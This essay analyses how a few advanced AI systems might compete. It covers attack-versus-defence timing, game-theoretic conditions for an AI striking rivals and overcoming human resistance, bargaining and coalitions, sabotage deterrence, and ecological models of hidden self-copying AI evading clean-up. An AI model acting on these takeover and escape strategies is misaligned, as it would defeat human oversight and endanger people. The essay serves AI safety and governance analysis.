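Whether defence takes longer than attack may depend on how much each side spends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 work on what they call offence-defence scaling, meaning that the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. Suppose A searches B's software for weaknesses to exploit, while B searches it for weaknesses to repair. If each finds just one out of many, they will probably find different ones, and A can get in. If B finds almost all of them, A has little left to exploit.

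For example, suppose B's software has 20 weaknesses, and each side has the same chance of finding each one, independently of the other side. A succeeds if it finds at least one weakness that B has missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given weakness | A's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When both sides put more effort into searching for software weaknesses, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The first systems to finish their takeoff might therefore face a dangerous period that ends once they can search their own software almost completely. But a defender that is improving itself keeps changing its software, and each change can add new weaknesses.

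Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it fairly likely that defence will take longer than attack. Beren Millidge, who writes a blog about AI, thinks that cyber conflict generally favours defence, especially if the defender has AI security engineers. But he suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Evaluations of AI systems' cyber skills can help estimate attack times, but a test against a fixed target doesn't measure how quickly an equally capable defender could respond.

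### When a system would choose to attack

In the simplest version of the model, A always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let A choose whichever action has the higher expected value. Let V be the value to A of a successful attack, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. If A believes that its attack would succeed with probability q, attacking is worth qV + (1 − q)F on average. A should attack if this is greater than N, which means

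q > (N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose victory is worth 100 to A and not attacking is worth 50. The threshold then depends on how bad failure would be:

| Value of a failed attack | Chance of success A needs |
|---|---|
| 50 | any chance above zero |
| 40 | 17% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −100 | 75% |

With the 34% chance calculated above, A would attack if failure were worth 40 but not if it were worth 0. A failed attack could hurt A because B might retaliate or stop trading with it. If B would do neither, A risks little more than wasted effort.

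A higher value of peace also makes A more cautious. If trade with B makes peace worth 90 to A, then A needs an 83% chance of success to justify attacking, even when a failed attack is still worth 40. Peace is worth less to A if B might later overtake it and attack. A's designers could also limit how much A gains from having everything. If victory were worth only 60, peace 50 and failure 40, A would need a 50% chance of success.

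Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will almost always attack and defenders will almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The prediction about defenders is convincing, since a defender loses everything if the attack succeeds. The prediction about attackers depends on the attacker valuing victory far more than peace and seeing failure as hardly worse than peace. An AI system with wide-ranging goals and no need for trade might have such preferences, but that assumption about its goals has to come from outside the model.

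B could also attack A. Since B starts late, it succeeds only if attack time plus lag is less than A's defence time. A may also strike first while B is preparing an attack instead of a defence. B therefore has a stronger reason to defend itself than to attack.

### Several rivals and doubt about who leads

If C also exists, A has to defeat both B and C to be the only system left. It may need to divide its resources between two attacks, and each rival may complete a defence in time.

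The chance that system A defeats both B and C depends on how the two outcomes are related. Suppose A has a 60% chance against each. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of defeating both would be the product of the two, 36%. If B and C ran the same software, one weakness could expose both, and the chance might be as high as 60%. If an attack on one always warned the other, it could be as low as 20%.

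The earlier example with normal distributions shows how dependence can arise even if B and C have nothing in common. Suppose A has a 34% chance of defeating each of them and attacks both at once without being slowed down. Its chance of defeating both is about 22%, rather than the 12% found by multiplying the two chances, because both outcomes depend on the same attack time. If A's preparations go faster than expected, both rivals are in more danger.

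A may also be wrong about how many rivals it has. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) describes a model with an open list of agents, in which no attack is certain to work. An agent can attack only those it has located, meaning those it believes its attack might damage. It can attack a located agent, collaborate with it or do neither. Applied to A, the model implies that defeating B and C would not prove that A was alone, and that the attack might alert a secret project A had not located.

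Uncertainty about who leads also discourages attack. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, defences take 20, and the follower is 20 days behind the leader. The leader's attack succeeds because the follower's defences won't be ready until day 40, but an attack by the follower fails. A system that considers itself equally likely to be the leader or the follower therefore has at best a 50% chance of success. It also risks an attack by the real leader while it is building weapons instead of defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect more rivals and more secrecy about capabilities to shift systems from attack towards defence, making it less likely that only one remains.

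### Defences that wear out and conflicts that continue

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a finished defence protects a system from every later attack. This is implausible if both systems keep improving. If system A had a 2% chance of breaking through system B's defence each month, B would have only a 30% chance of surviving for five years. B could survive indefinitely only if the monthly risk kept falling fast enough. The model may therefore overstate how often several systems coexist in the long run, even though it favours the attacker in the short run.

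By contrast, assuming that a successful attack disables B permanently overstates what A gains by attacking. If B's developers can restore it from a backup, the attack only gives A some extra time, and A now has an enemy.

The model also treats the conflict as a single decision. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that a leader has little reason to defend itself, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. But if the conflict continues, B can strike back after surviving, and A has spent its time on attack. A failed attack could then lead to A's destruction, so A would need a higher chance of success before attacking. Repeated encounters also give A more opportunities to attack, however, and B has to survive all of them.

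Each system in the model also chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. If B could see A preparing an attack, A would have to consider how likely B is to defend itself. Many attacks would therefore be pointless unless A could hide its preparations and so keep its chance of success.

### The risk of waiting and the risk of striking early

Waiting can make A stronger, but new rivals may appear in the meantime. In an argument from 2022, this is a battle royale in which every AI system wants to control everything and only one can win. A system that attacks too early is too weak to overcome human resistance, but if it waits too long, it has too many AI rivals.

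In a simple model, a system's chance of ending up in control is its chance of overcoming human resistance divided by the number of competing systems, including itself. Suppose the chance of overcoming human resistance starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of systems starts at one and grows by half every year. After six years, the system's chance of ending up in control is 64% divided by about 11.4, or 5.6%. Its best strategy is to wait until its chance of overcoming human resistance stops rising, and then attack before more rivals arrive.

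If the two growth rates are swapped, the chance of final success falls from 1% to about 0.4% within three years. The system's best option is then to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. A slowly improving system would therefore have more reason to take a desperate risk than a quickly improving one. Humans might see several failed attacks before any dangerous one, which would give them time to respond.

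The calculation relies on the strong assumptions that every system wants everything, that each has the same chance of beating the others, and that more keep arriving. If building a competitive system requires enormous data centres, the number of rivals may hardly grow, and A would risk little by waiting. A would also have less reason to attack if it could accept a share of what it wants, but the battle royale argument assumes that it can't.

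### Why rivals usually have a deal available

The models so far leave out negotiation, which is a serious omission. The political scientist James Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys things both sides value, so there is normally some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents that agreement.

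Suppose A and B can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20, and each has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

Suppose A has probability p of winning a war against B, and the war would do A and B damage worth a and b, as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − a and p + b. A larger p shifts this range in A's favour but does not remove it, so being stronger is not enough to explain why A would attack. For example, if A has an 80% chance of winning and war would do each side damage worth a tenth of the prize, both would accept any split that gives A between 70% and 90%.

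This holds if neither side likes to gamble with everything it has and if they can divide the prize. An AI system might differ from most governments in both respects. A system that cares only about complete control might prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guarantee of getting half. A and B might also want to use the same resource in incompatible ways. Even then, they could take turns, offer something else in exchange, or draw lots with the same odds as a war but much smaller losses. Powell (2006) argues that when the parties cannot divide what they are fighting over, the underlying problem is one of commitment. The loser of the lottery, for example, might refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

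### Hidden strength

Private information is one obstacle to a deal. If A and B are both sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war over the $100, and no split can satisfy both. They could avoid this by showing each other their strength, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. A may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it, because if A reveals a weakness in B's defences that it plans to exploit, B can repair it.

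A system might then fight to demonstrate strength that it can't prove with words. Fearon notes that states sometimes use war in this way, or fight over a minor dispute so that other states don't expect them to give in. In the three-system case, A could attack C partly to convince B that resistance is useless.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between AI systems and people. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there have been no previous wars of this kind to learn from, and humans and AI systems may interpret the same evidence differently. The first two reasons would also apply to A and B. They might interpret evidence more similarly than humans and AI systems would, especially if their developers used the same data and methods, but secret discoveries would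 still leave them with different information.

Secrecy has opposite effects in the two theories. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a system is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it leads. In Fearon's theory, hidden strength can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein attribute the difference to their assumption that the systems in their model can't bargain. Whether openness would make A, B and C safer therefore depends on whether they can make and keep agreements.

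### Promises that a growing system cannot make

A and B might know each other's strength perfectly and still fail to agree, because one of them will later gain by breaking the agreement. One version of this commitment problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to punish the attacker.

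No stable split exists if the gain from striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 30% chance if it strikes second, so that striking first is worth 50% of the prize. If war costs each side 20% of the prize, at least one of them will prefer to attack however they split it. If war costs each side 30%, a stable split is possible. Fearon doubts that such an extreme case has caused wars between states, and says that even in 1914 leaders did not reason this way. But in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, one strike can decide the whole conflict, which is a much larger first-strike advantage than European armies had.

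The other version concerns a change in power and applies directly to AI systems that improve at different rates. Suppose A and B divide the output of the world's data centres month by month. Each month counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so having all the output for ever is worth ten times the first month's output. B would lose one month's output by going to war. Today each side would win with a probability of 50%, so a war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 months' output to B.

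If B waits, A's chance of winning will rise to 57% from the second month onwards. A can then demand 67% of the output, because B would do no better by fighting. Even if A gives B everything in the first month, peace is worth only 1 + 9 × 0.33 = 3.97 to B, slightly less than the 4 it expects from attacking at once, so B attacks. If A's chance rose only to 55%, peace would be worth 4.15 and B would accept it.

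Fearon's general condition for such a preventive attack is

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. Even without the threat of an attack by A, B fears the poor terms it would have to accept once A is stronger. Both would be better off if A could commit to never using its new strength in bargaining, but nothing forces A to keep such a promise.

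Which system has a reason to strike early depends on the returns to self-improvement, measured here by b. Suppose system A is more capable than system B, and the chance of victory depends on the ratio of their capabilities. If b is above 1, A keeps pulling away, so B has a reason to attack before its chances get worse. If b is below 1, B is catching up, so A has a reason to strike early. If b equals 1, the ratio stays the same, so self-improvement gives neither a reason to strike early. Sudden jumps in capability are more dangerous than steady growth. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational rivals may be able to adjust their agreement step by step if power changes gradually.

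Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that these problems would generally prevent agreements between AI systems. If B gives something up to keep the peace, A can take it and still attack later. Concessions such as chips would also make A stronger. They allow exceptions if designers give the systems a basic drive to tell the truth and keep their word, or if there is much to gain from trade.

A might also avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon compares this to the European powers' practice of compensating each other for territorial gains. A could share its discoveries with B, or give B enough of the new chips to keep each side's chances of victory unchanged. A would lose some of its lead, but it could lose less than it would in a war.

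Agreements to limit AI development also depend on how much time the other side has to react to a breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between rival countries, in which one could secretly resume work and overtake the other. The time available to detect a breach is the time the cheater needs to catch up, minus the time the other country needs to restart its own programme. If catching up takes 90 days and restarting takes 30, inspectors have 60 days to discover the breach. If growing computing power cuts the catch-up time to 40 days, they have only 10. The visible lead may be the same in both cases, so its size alone doesn't show how long the agreement can last. Monitoring becomes more expensive as the time for detection shrinks, until it costs more than the agreement is worth.

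### Coalitions against the leader

With three systems, B and C can join forces against A. Millidge expects weaker AI systems to combine against a leader, much as people do in strategy games such as Civilization. The largest empire in these games has more land and science, which help it grow even faster, and it usually beats opponents that don't plan together. Human players recognise the danger and ally against it, and after some players switch sides, they often settle into two blocs of roughly equal strength.

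Suppose a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total capability in the conflict. If A has 1.7 units and B and C have 1 each, A has a 63% chance of beating either one alone, but only a 46% chance against both together. If A had 31 units, as it could after a few months of accelerating growth, it would have a 94% chance against the coalition. Millidge therefore makes an exception for extremely fast growth, and for a leader that has already gained a decisive advantage.

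The coalition also has to form in time. In the example with a 60-day lag and a 30-day attack, A disables B before B finishes its takeoff, so C has no other system to join. Millidge's argument applies best when several systems emerge at about the same time and none can eliminate another quickly. States have also allied against a stronger power, but they usually had years to do so.

A coalition between AI systems also faces commitment problems. A could offer B half of C's resources in return for help. If capabilities simply add, A would then have 2.2 units and B 1.5, and B would no longer have an ally. B should refuse unless it can trust A afterwards. But B also can't be sure that C will refuse a similar offer. The danger of being left alone could keep B and C allied, or it could lead each to try to make a deal with A first.

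### A deal between two AIs

Two systems could also agree to share control instead of fighting. Millidge gives an example from the scenario *AI 2027*. In one version, the AI of a fictional company called OpenBrain takes over the world. In another, it joins with the second most powerful AI, from the Chinese project DeepCent, to divide the world between them.

Fearon's theory explains why a stronger and a weaker AI system might both accept a division of the prize instead of fighting over it. If the weaker system had a 20% chance of winning a war in which each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize, it would accept any share above 10%, and the stronger system would give up as much as 30%. Millidge similarly suggests that AI systems might share resources in proportion to their power.

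Keeping the agreement is harder. If the stronger system continues to grow faster, it will soon have reason to renegotiate. AI systems might solve this problem in ways that states can't, for example by building a joint successor that pursues a fixed mixture of their goals and handing their computers over to it. Each would have to check that the other had not hidden a copy of itself or tampered with the successor. A successful handover would leave only one system, even though neither had defeated the other. They would remain two systems if they kept separate computers and could still harm each other. In either case, a third system left out of the deal could lose everything.

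### Deterrence by sabotage

B could instead try to make an attack or a bid for dominance too dangerous for A. Nuclear deterrence does this by threatening retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a nuclear first strike pays:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

In this formula, π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a loss that the attacker suffers in either case. If I is 10 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 22. At 50% the prize must exceed 120, and at 10% it must exceed 1,000.

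The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI, because it assumes that the first aligned AGI would dominate the second mover in every field. The loser would then have nothing to retaliate with, and waiting would not make anyone safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions that assumption. Very advanced AI might be decisive against a country with today's AI, but not against one whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength might still depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a rival could catch up by stealing the leader's weights.

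Rivals could also act before the leader is ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state holds back from an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI because it knows its rivals would sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible measures ranging from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres, and points to precedents such as Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War. It says the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

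If a state can sabotage A in this way, a slower takeoff would make a single winner less likely. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, B can do nothing until its own takeoff ends, but a state can sabotage A with the means it already has. If A's takeoff lasts 60 days and its attack takes another 30, the state has 90 days to notice the danger and act.

Critics doubt that states could use those days well. The main objection in *Refining MAIM*, by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that nobody has set clear limits whose breach would trigger sabotage, that other states could not monitor such limits, and that the threat may not be credible. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a state may not know who sabotaged it and may be unable to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how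 hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

Poor visibility could lead a state to attack unnecessarily, as well as to miss real bids for dominance. Suppose a rival makes such a bid in one month out of twenty. The state's intelligence service detects 90% of these bids, but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other months. Only about a third of the alarms would be real. If the state acted on every alarm, most of its sabotage would hit projects that posed no immediate threat, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

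Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's AI project endangered their survival. They want stabilising measures that turn this tendency into working deterrence. This reasonably answers the claim that states should not rely on sabotage, since states may do so without adopting any doctrine, but it gives less support to the idea that the resulting deterrence would be stable.

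The debate about MAIM mostly concerns states that control their AI. An AI system acting for itself could be harder to deter, because B can threaten only computers that it can find and reach, and A could keep working copies elsewhere. Until A has such copies, it depends on a few large data centres and the people who run them.

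## What ecology says about communities with few members

A could also outcompete B slowly, without attacking it, if A's operators earned slightly more from each chip than B's did and kept buying more chips. Ecologists have studied this kind of slow elimination for about a century. Their equations show when two competitors can both survive, and they have tested these equations on living populations that compete for the same food.

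### The equations of competition

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard model of competition in the 1920s and early 1930s. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, give it for any number of populations. With two populations, it amounts to this pair of equations:

dN₁/dt = r₁ × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂ × N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂ × N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁ × N₁) / K₂)

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, t is time, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which the sizes change.
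- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each population would grow if it were very small and had no competitor.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, meaning the sizes at which each population would stop growing if it were alone.
- α₁₂ and α₂₁ are the competition coefficients. α₁₂ is the effect of one member of population 2 on population 1, compared with the effect of one more member of population 1. α₂₁ is the same for the effect of population 1 on population 2.

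If α₁₂ is 0.5, for example, two members of population 2 slow population 1's growth as much as one extra member of population 1 would.

For AI systems, population size could mean the number of data centres that run a system. Suppose system B could sustain 100 data centres without system A, but only 70 when A runs 40. A's 40 data centres reduce B's total by 30, so the coefficient for A's effect on B is 30/40, or 0.75. A real estimate would be harder because the total number of data centres keeps growing.

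### Coexistence, exclusion and founder control

A population's long-term survival depends on whether it can grow back after becoming rare. Suppose population 1 has reached its capacity, K₁, and population 2 has only a few members. N₂ is then almost zero, and by the second equation each member of population 2 adds to it at the rate

r₂ × (1 − α₂₁ × K₁ / K₂)

This is positive if α₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁, so population 2 grows back. If α₂₁ is greater, population 2 dies out. By the same reasoning, population 1 can grow back if α₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂. This gives four possible cases:

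| Can population 1 grow back? | Can population 2 grow back? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both survive (coexistence) |
| Yes | No | Population 1 eliminates population 2 |
| No | Yes | Population 2 eliminates population 1 |
| No | No | The starting sizes decide (founder control) |

The outcome of competition between two identical populations depends heavily on the coefficients. Suppose each has a capacity of 1 and a growth rate of 1 per month. If both coefficients are 0.5, the populations stop changing when N = 1 − 0.5 × N, which gives N = 2/3. Each settles at two thirds of its capacity, whatever its starting size. If A began with 1.7 times as many data centres as B, the two would still end up equal.

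If both coefficients are 1.5, the population that starts larger eliminates the other, although neither is the better competitor. The two balance when N = 1 − 1.5 × N, or N = 0.4, but any difference between them upsets this balance. If population 1 is at 0.41 and population 2 at 0.39, the growth rate of population 1 is 1 − 0.41 − 1.5 × 0.39 = 0.005, so it grows by 0.5% per month while population 2 shrinks by 0.5%. The gap widens faster as it grows, and after about two years population 2 makes up only 1% of the total. If the populations start at 0.5 and 0.3, population 2 falls to that share in little more than a year.

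Two populations rarely both have competition coefficients above 1 just because they eat the same food. Usually they must also harm each other directly. In 1981 the biologists Lin Chao and Bruce Levin mixed two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, one of which released a poison that killed the other. In a well-mixed liquid, the poisonous strain had the advantage only if it made up more than about 2% of the bacteria. Below that, it produced too little poison to offset the burden of making it.

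The threshold in this experiment was far below half, so an attacker with a strong enough weapon can win even if it starts out smaller. In the equations, if population 1's coefficient against population 2 is 10 and population 2's coefficient against population 1 is 1.5, the tipping point comes when population 1 is about 5% of the total.

Sabotage between A and B could produce founder control in the same way. So could ordinary business practices, such as exclusive chip contracts, or customers' preference for the most widely used system. A small lead would then be enough for A to win. If A and B only competed for the same resources, A would also have to be the better competitor.

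### Gause's experiments

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested the equations in the laboratory and published his results in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). His best-known experiment used two species of single-celled organisms, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*. In each small tube he put 20 cells of one species, 20 of the other, or 20 of each. He fed them bacteria daily and regularly counted the cells in a sample.

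Each species' population grew and then levelled off when it was alone. In the shared tubes, both grew at first, but *P. caudatum* then declined, and *P. aurelia* replaced it within a few weeks.

Gause also paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, and this time both survived, though in smaller numbers than when each lived alone. *P. caudatum* fed mainly on bacteria floating in the tube, and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast at the bottom. Results like these led to the principle of competitive exclusion, under which two populations limited by the same resource in the same way do not coexist indefinitely.

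The principle follows from the equations if both coefficients are 1. Each population can then grow back only if its capacity, K, is greater than the other's, so the population with the larger capacity wins. To coexist, A and B would have to differ in whatever limits their growth. Serving different customers would not help if both were short of the same chips and electricity.

Gause's tubes were much simpler than nature, since the food supply was steady and the losing species had nowhere to go. *Leslie Population Models in Predator-Prey and Competitive Populations* (Gilman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) also matched the growth of his species, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, with a different model, which divides each population into age groups. The competitive exclusion principle is hard to refute, because when two species live together, ecologists can nearly always find some difference in how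 they live.

### The paradox of the plankton

The best-known challenge to competitive exclusion is the paradox of the plankton, which the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson named in 1961. He asked how dozens of species of microscopic algae could live in the same well-mixed lake or ocean water when they all needed light and the same few nutrients. If the principle held there, a few species should have eliminated the rest.

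Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions in the water change before any species can eliminate the others. One species does best in the cool water of spring and another in summer, so the advantage keeps shifting. In 1999 Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing also showed with a mathematical model that competition for several nutrients can itself make populations fluctuate endlessly, which lets more species survive than there are nutrients.

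Hutchinson's answer is plausible because exclusion can be very slow. Suppose two populations have the same growth rate and both competition coefficients are 1, but their capacities are 101 and 100. Even if each doubles every month when small, the ratio of the first to the second takes more than eight years to double.

Competition between AI developers is somewhat like competition between plankton as the seasons change. If a new model takes the lead every few months, perhaps no developer will stay ahead long enough to drive out the others. But this protects B only against slow elimination, because a cyberattack that deletes B's weights in a day leaves no time for the lead to change.

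### Three competitors

Results for pairs do not always carry over to groups of three. Bovier and Kraut write that mathematicians have fully analyzed competition between three populations, but not the general equations for four or more. Five or more populations can behave in arbitrarily complicated ways.

Three populations, unlike two, can form a circle in which each defeats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues reported an experiment with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain made a poison, one was vulnerable to it, and one was resistant. The poisonous strain killed the vulnerable one, the vulnerable one outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant one outgrew the poisonous one because it did not spend resources making poison.

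In shaken flasks, where every cell could meet every other, only the resistant strain survived. On undisturbed plates, where cells competed only with their neighbours, all three strains persisted. An AI system that can reach every rival at once over a network is more like a cell in the flask. If A can defeat B, B can defeat C, and C can defeat A, B might benefit from protecting C even if the two are not allies. If C is the only system that can defeat A, then without C nothing stops A from eliminating B.

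### Are small communities less stable?

It might seem that a community with few members must be unstable, because any change in one member has a large effect on the others. The ecologist Robert May published a result in 1972 that points the other way. He studied imaginary communities with n members, in which each member affects any other with probability c. He chose the strengths of these effects at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, measured relative to how strongly each member limits its own growth. For large n, such a community almost certainly returns to balance after a small disturbance if

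σ × √(n × c) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left-hand side is greater than 1.

Suppose every member affects every other, so c is 1, and σ is 0.3. For three members the left-hand side is about 0.52, so the community should be stable. For a hundred it is 3, so the community should be unstable, with the change coming at about 11 members. The formula is only a rough guide for a community as small as three, and real communities are not random, but it doesn't support the idea that having few members causes instability.

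How strongly the members of a small community affect each other matters more than how many there are. A balance between two competitors is stable only if the product of their competition coefficients, α₁₂ × α₂₁, is less than 1. Both examples have two members, but the product is 0.25 where both populations survive and 2.25 in the example where one eliminates the other.

More than two identical competitors can all coexist as long as every competition coefficient is below 1, but larger groups recover more slowly from imbalances. With coefficients of 0.5 and a growth rate of 1 per month, a small imbalance halves in about two months with two populations, just under three months with three, and almost six years with a hundred.

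The averaging argument favours large communities because the ups and downs of individual members partly cancel out. If each member's output varies independently by 30% around its average, total output varies by 30% divided by the square root of the number of members. That is about 17% for three members and 3% for a hundred.

Like the earlier argument about aligned systems, this one depends on the members being independent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* that failures of AI systems built on the same model may be correlated. If each pair of members had a correlation of 0.5, increasing their number from three to a hundred would reduce the variation in total output only from about 24% to 21%.

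May's criterion and the averaging argument are compatible, because the first is about whether the members return to their earlier balance after a small disturbance and the second is about how much the total fluctuates. The danger for B is that its own numbers fall to zero and never recover, which ecologists would call a failure of persistence.

The combined population gives almost no indication of this danger. In the example with coefficients of 1.5, it rises by a quarter, from 80% to 100% of one population's capacity, while one of the two populations disappears. Customers of A and B might likewise see AI services grow steadily overall while B was failing.

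May's criterion is closer to B's problem but doesn't settle it. Populations that never return to balance can rise and fall forever without dying out, as Lotka and Volterra found for predators and their prey. A community that recovers from every small disturbance can still lose a member to a single large one.

The better test for B is whether it could grow back from almost nothing. Many plants survive a bad year as seeds in the soil, and backup copies of B's weights could play a similar role. If A's effect on B is weak enough for coexistence, a restored B would regain its old size. Under founder control, where the established competitor keeps the other out, B would fail again. Backups would then be of little use unless someone also gave B protected resources or weakened A.

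### Bad luck in small numbers

Chance can also eliminate a competitor that is just as good as the others. Bovier and Kraut describe a standard model in which a population has two equally good types, and each member of the next generation copies the type of a randomly chosen member of the present one. The two types' shares drift randomly until one type is eventually lost.

Suppose four data centres run AI systems, two running A and two running B, and each year every operator switches to the system used by a randomly chosen data centre. The chance that all four run the same system after one year is 12.5%. With a hundred data centres, split equally, the chance is practically zero. Each system's chance of eventually running in every data centre equals its starting share.

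The danger here comes from having few data centres. Even if A and B were the only two systems in the world, they could be safe from this kind of bad luck if each ran in thousands of independent places.

### Natural selection and the goals of AI systems

Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems, and discuss how to use them in governance. An indicator based on the competition equations would need precise data. Two identical systems would coexist if their competition coefficients were 0.9, but one would eliminate the other if the coefficients were 1.1, so an estimate of "about 1" would be too imprecise to predict which would happen.

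Others are more concerned with what kind of system would survive. The models of conflict in the previous section predict that A will attack if it values victory far more than peace, but they do not explain why it would have such goals. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued in 2023 that natural selection would produce them.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, traces Hendrycks's argument to the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit the differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three. Selection usually favours selfish creatures, and helpfulness evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can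 return a favour. Hendrycks doubts these circumstances would hold for very advanced AI, so he expects the most selfish and dominant systems to prevail.

With only three systems, however, selection has few variants to act on. In Bovier and Kraut's models, an advantage reliably outweighs chance only if it is large compared with 1 divided by the number of members. An advantage of 1% is large enough in a population of 1,000, but in a population of ten, the outcome still depends heavily on chance even with an advantage of 10%. Selection could act more strongly inside each company, where developers try out many versions of a model and keep those that best meet their own criteria.

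Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders also choose which animals reproduce, but they often pick the tame ones. Companies that compete fiercely for customers may likewise prefer obedient systems, because customers do. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that go "feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision.

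### The debate about evolvable AI

How close AI was to evolving outside human control was disputed in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn of AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario, partly because these have appeared even in very simple evolving programs.

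The most important argument in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that imperfect control makes matters worse, because any incomplete attempt to stop systems from reproducing favours those best able to escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

This could happen quickly. Suppose a million copies of a system are spreading on the internet and ten of them have a trait that helps them hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of hidden to ordinary copies by 50. Hidden copies make up about 2% of the total after two rounds, 56% after three and 98% after four.

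In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that current AI is still firmly in the breeder scenario. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the code of AI agents and keeps the promising versions, as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry notes that humans chose the programming tests that determine which versions reproduce. He also rejects the claim that selection becomes blind when thousands of users modify and copy models, since thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred plants and animals in many different directions without central coordination.

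The two sides disagree most about intelligence. Müller and his co-authors argue that breeding AI for intelligence might make it harder to control, unlike breeding cows for milk. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence about general AI systems, though, because they can only choose chess moves.

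Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. This concern is reasonable, because if a system fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI models copied themselves without permission. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

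Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding what went on inside their animals. But a badly bred dog could harm only the people near it, so breeders had a chance to learn from their mistakes that the developers of A might not have.

A more practical way to settle the dispute would be to test individual systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

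- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- The copies keep inherited features, such as memories, tools or code.
- Something produces variation, for example retraining or self-modification.
- Some pressure favours certain variants, such as test scores, revenue or success in avoiding removal.
- The system has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

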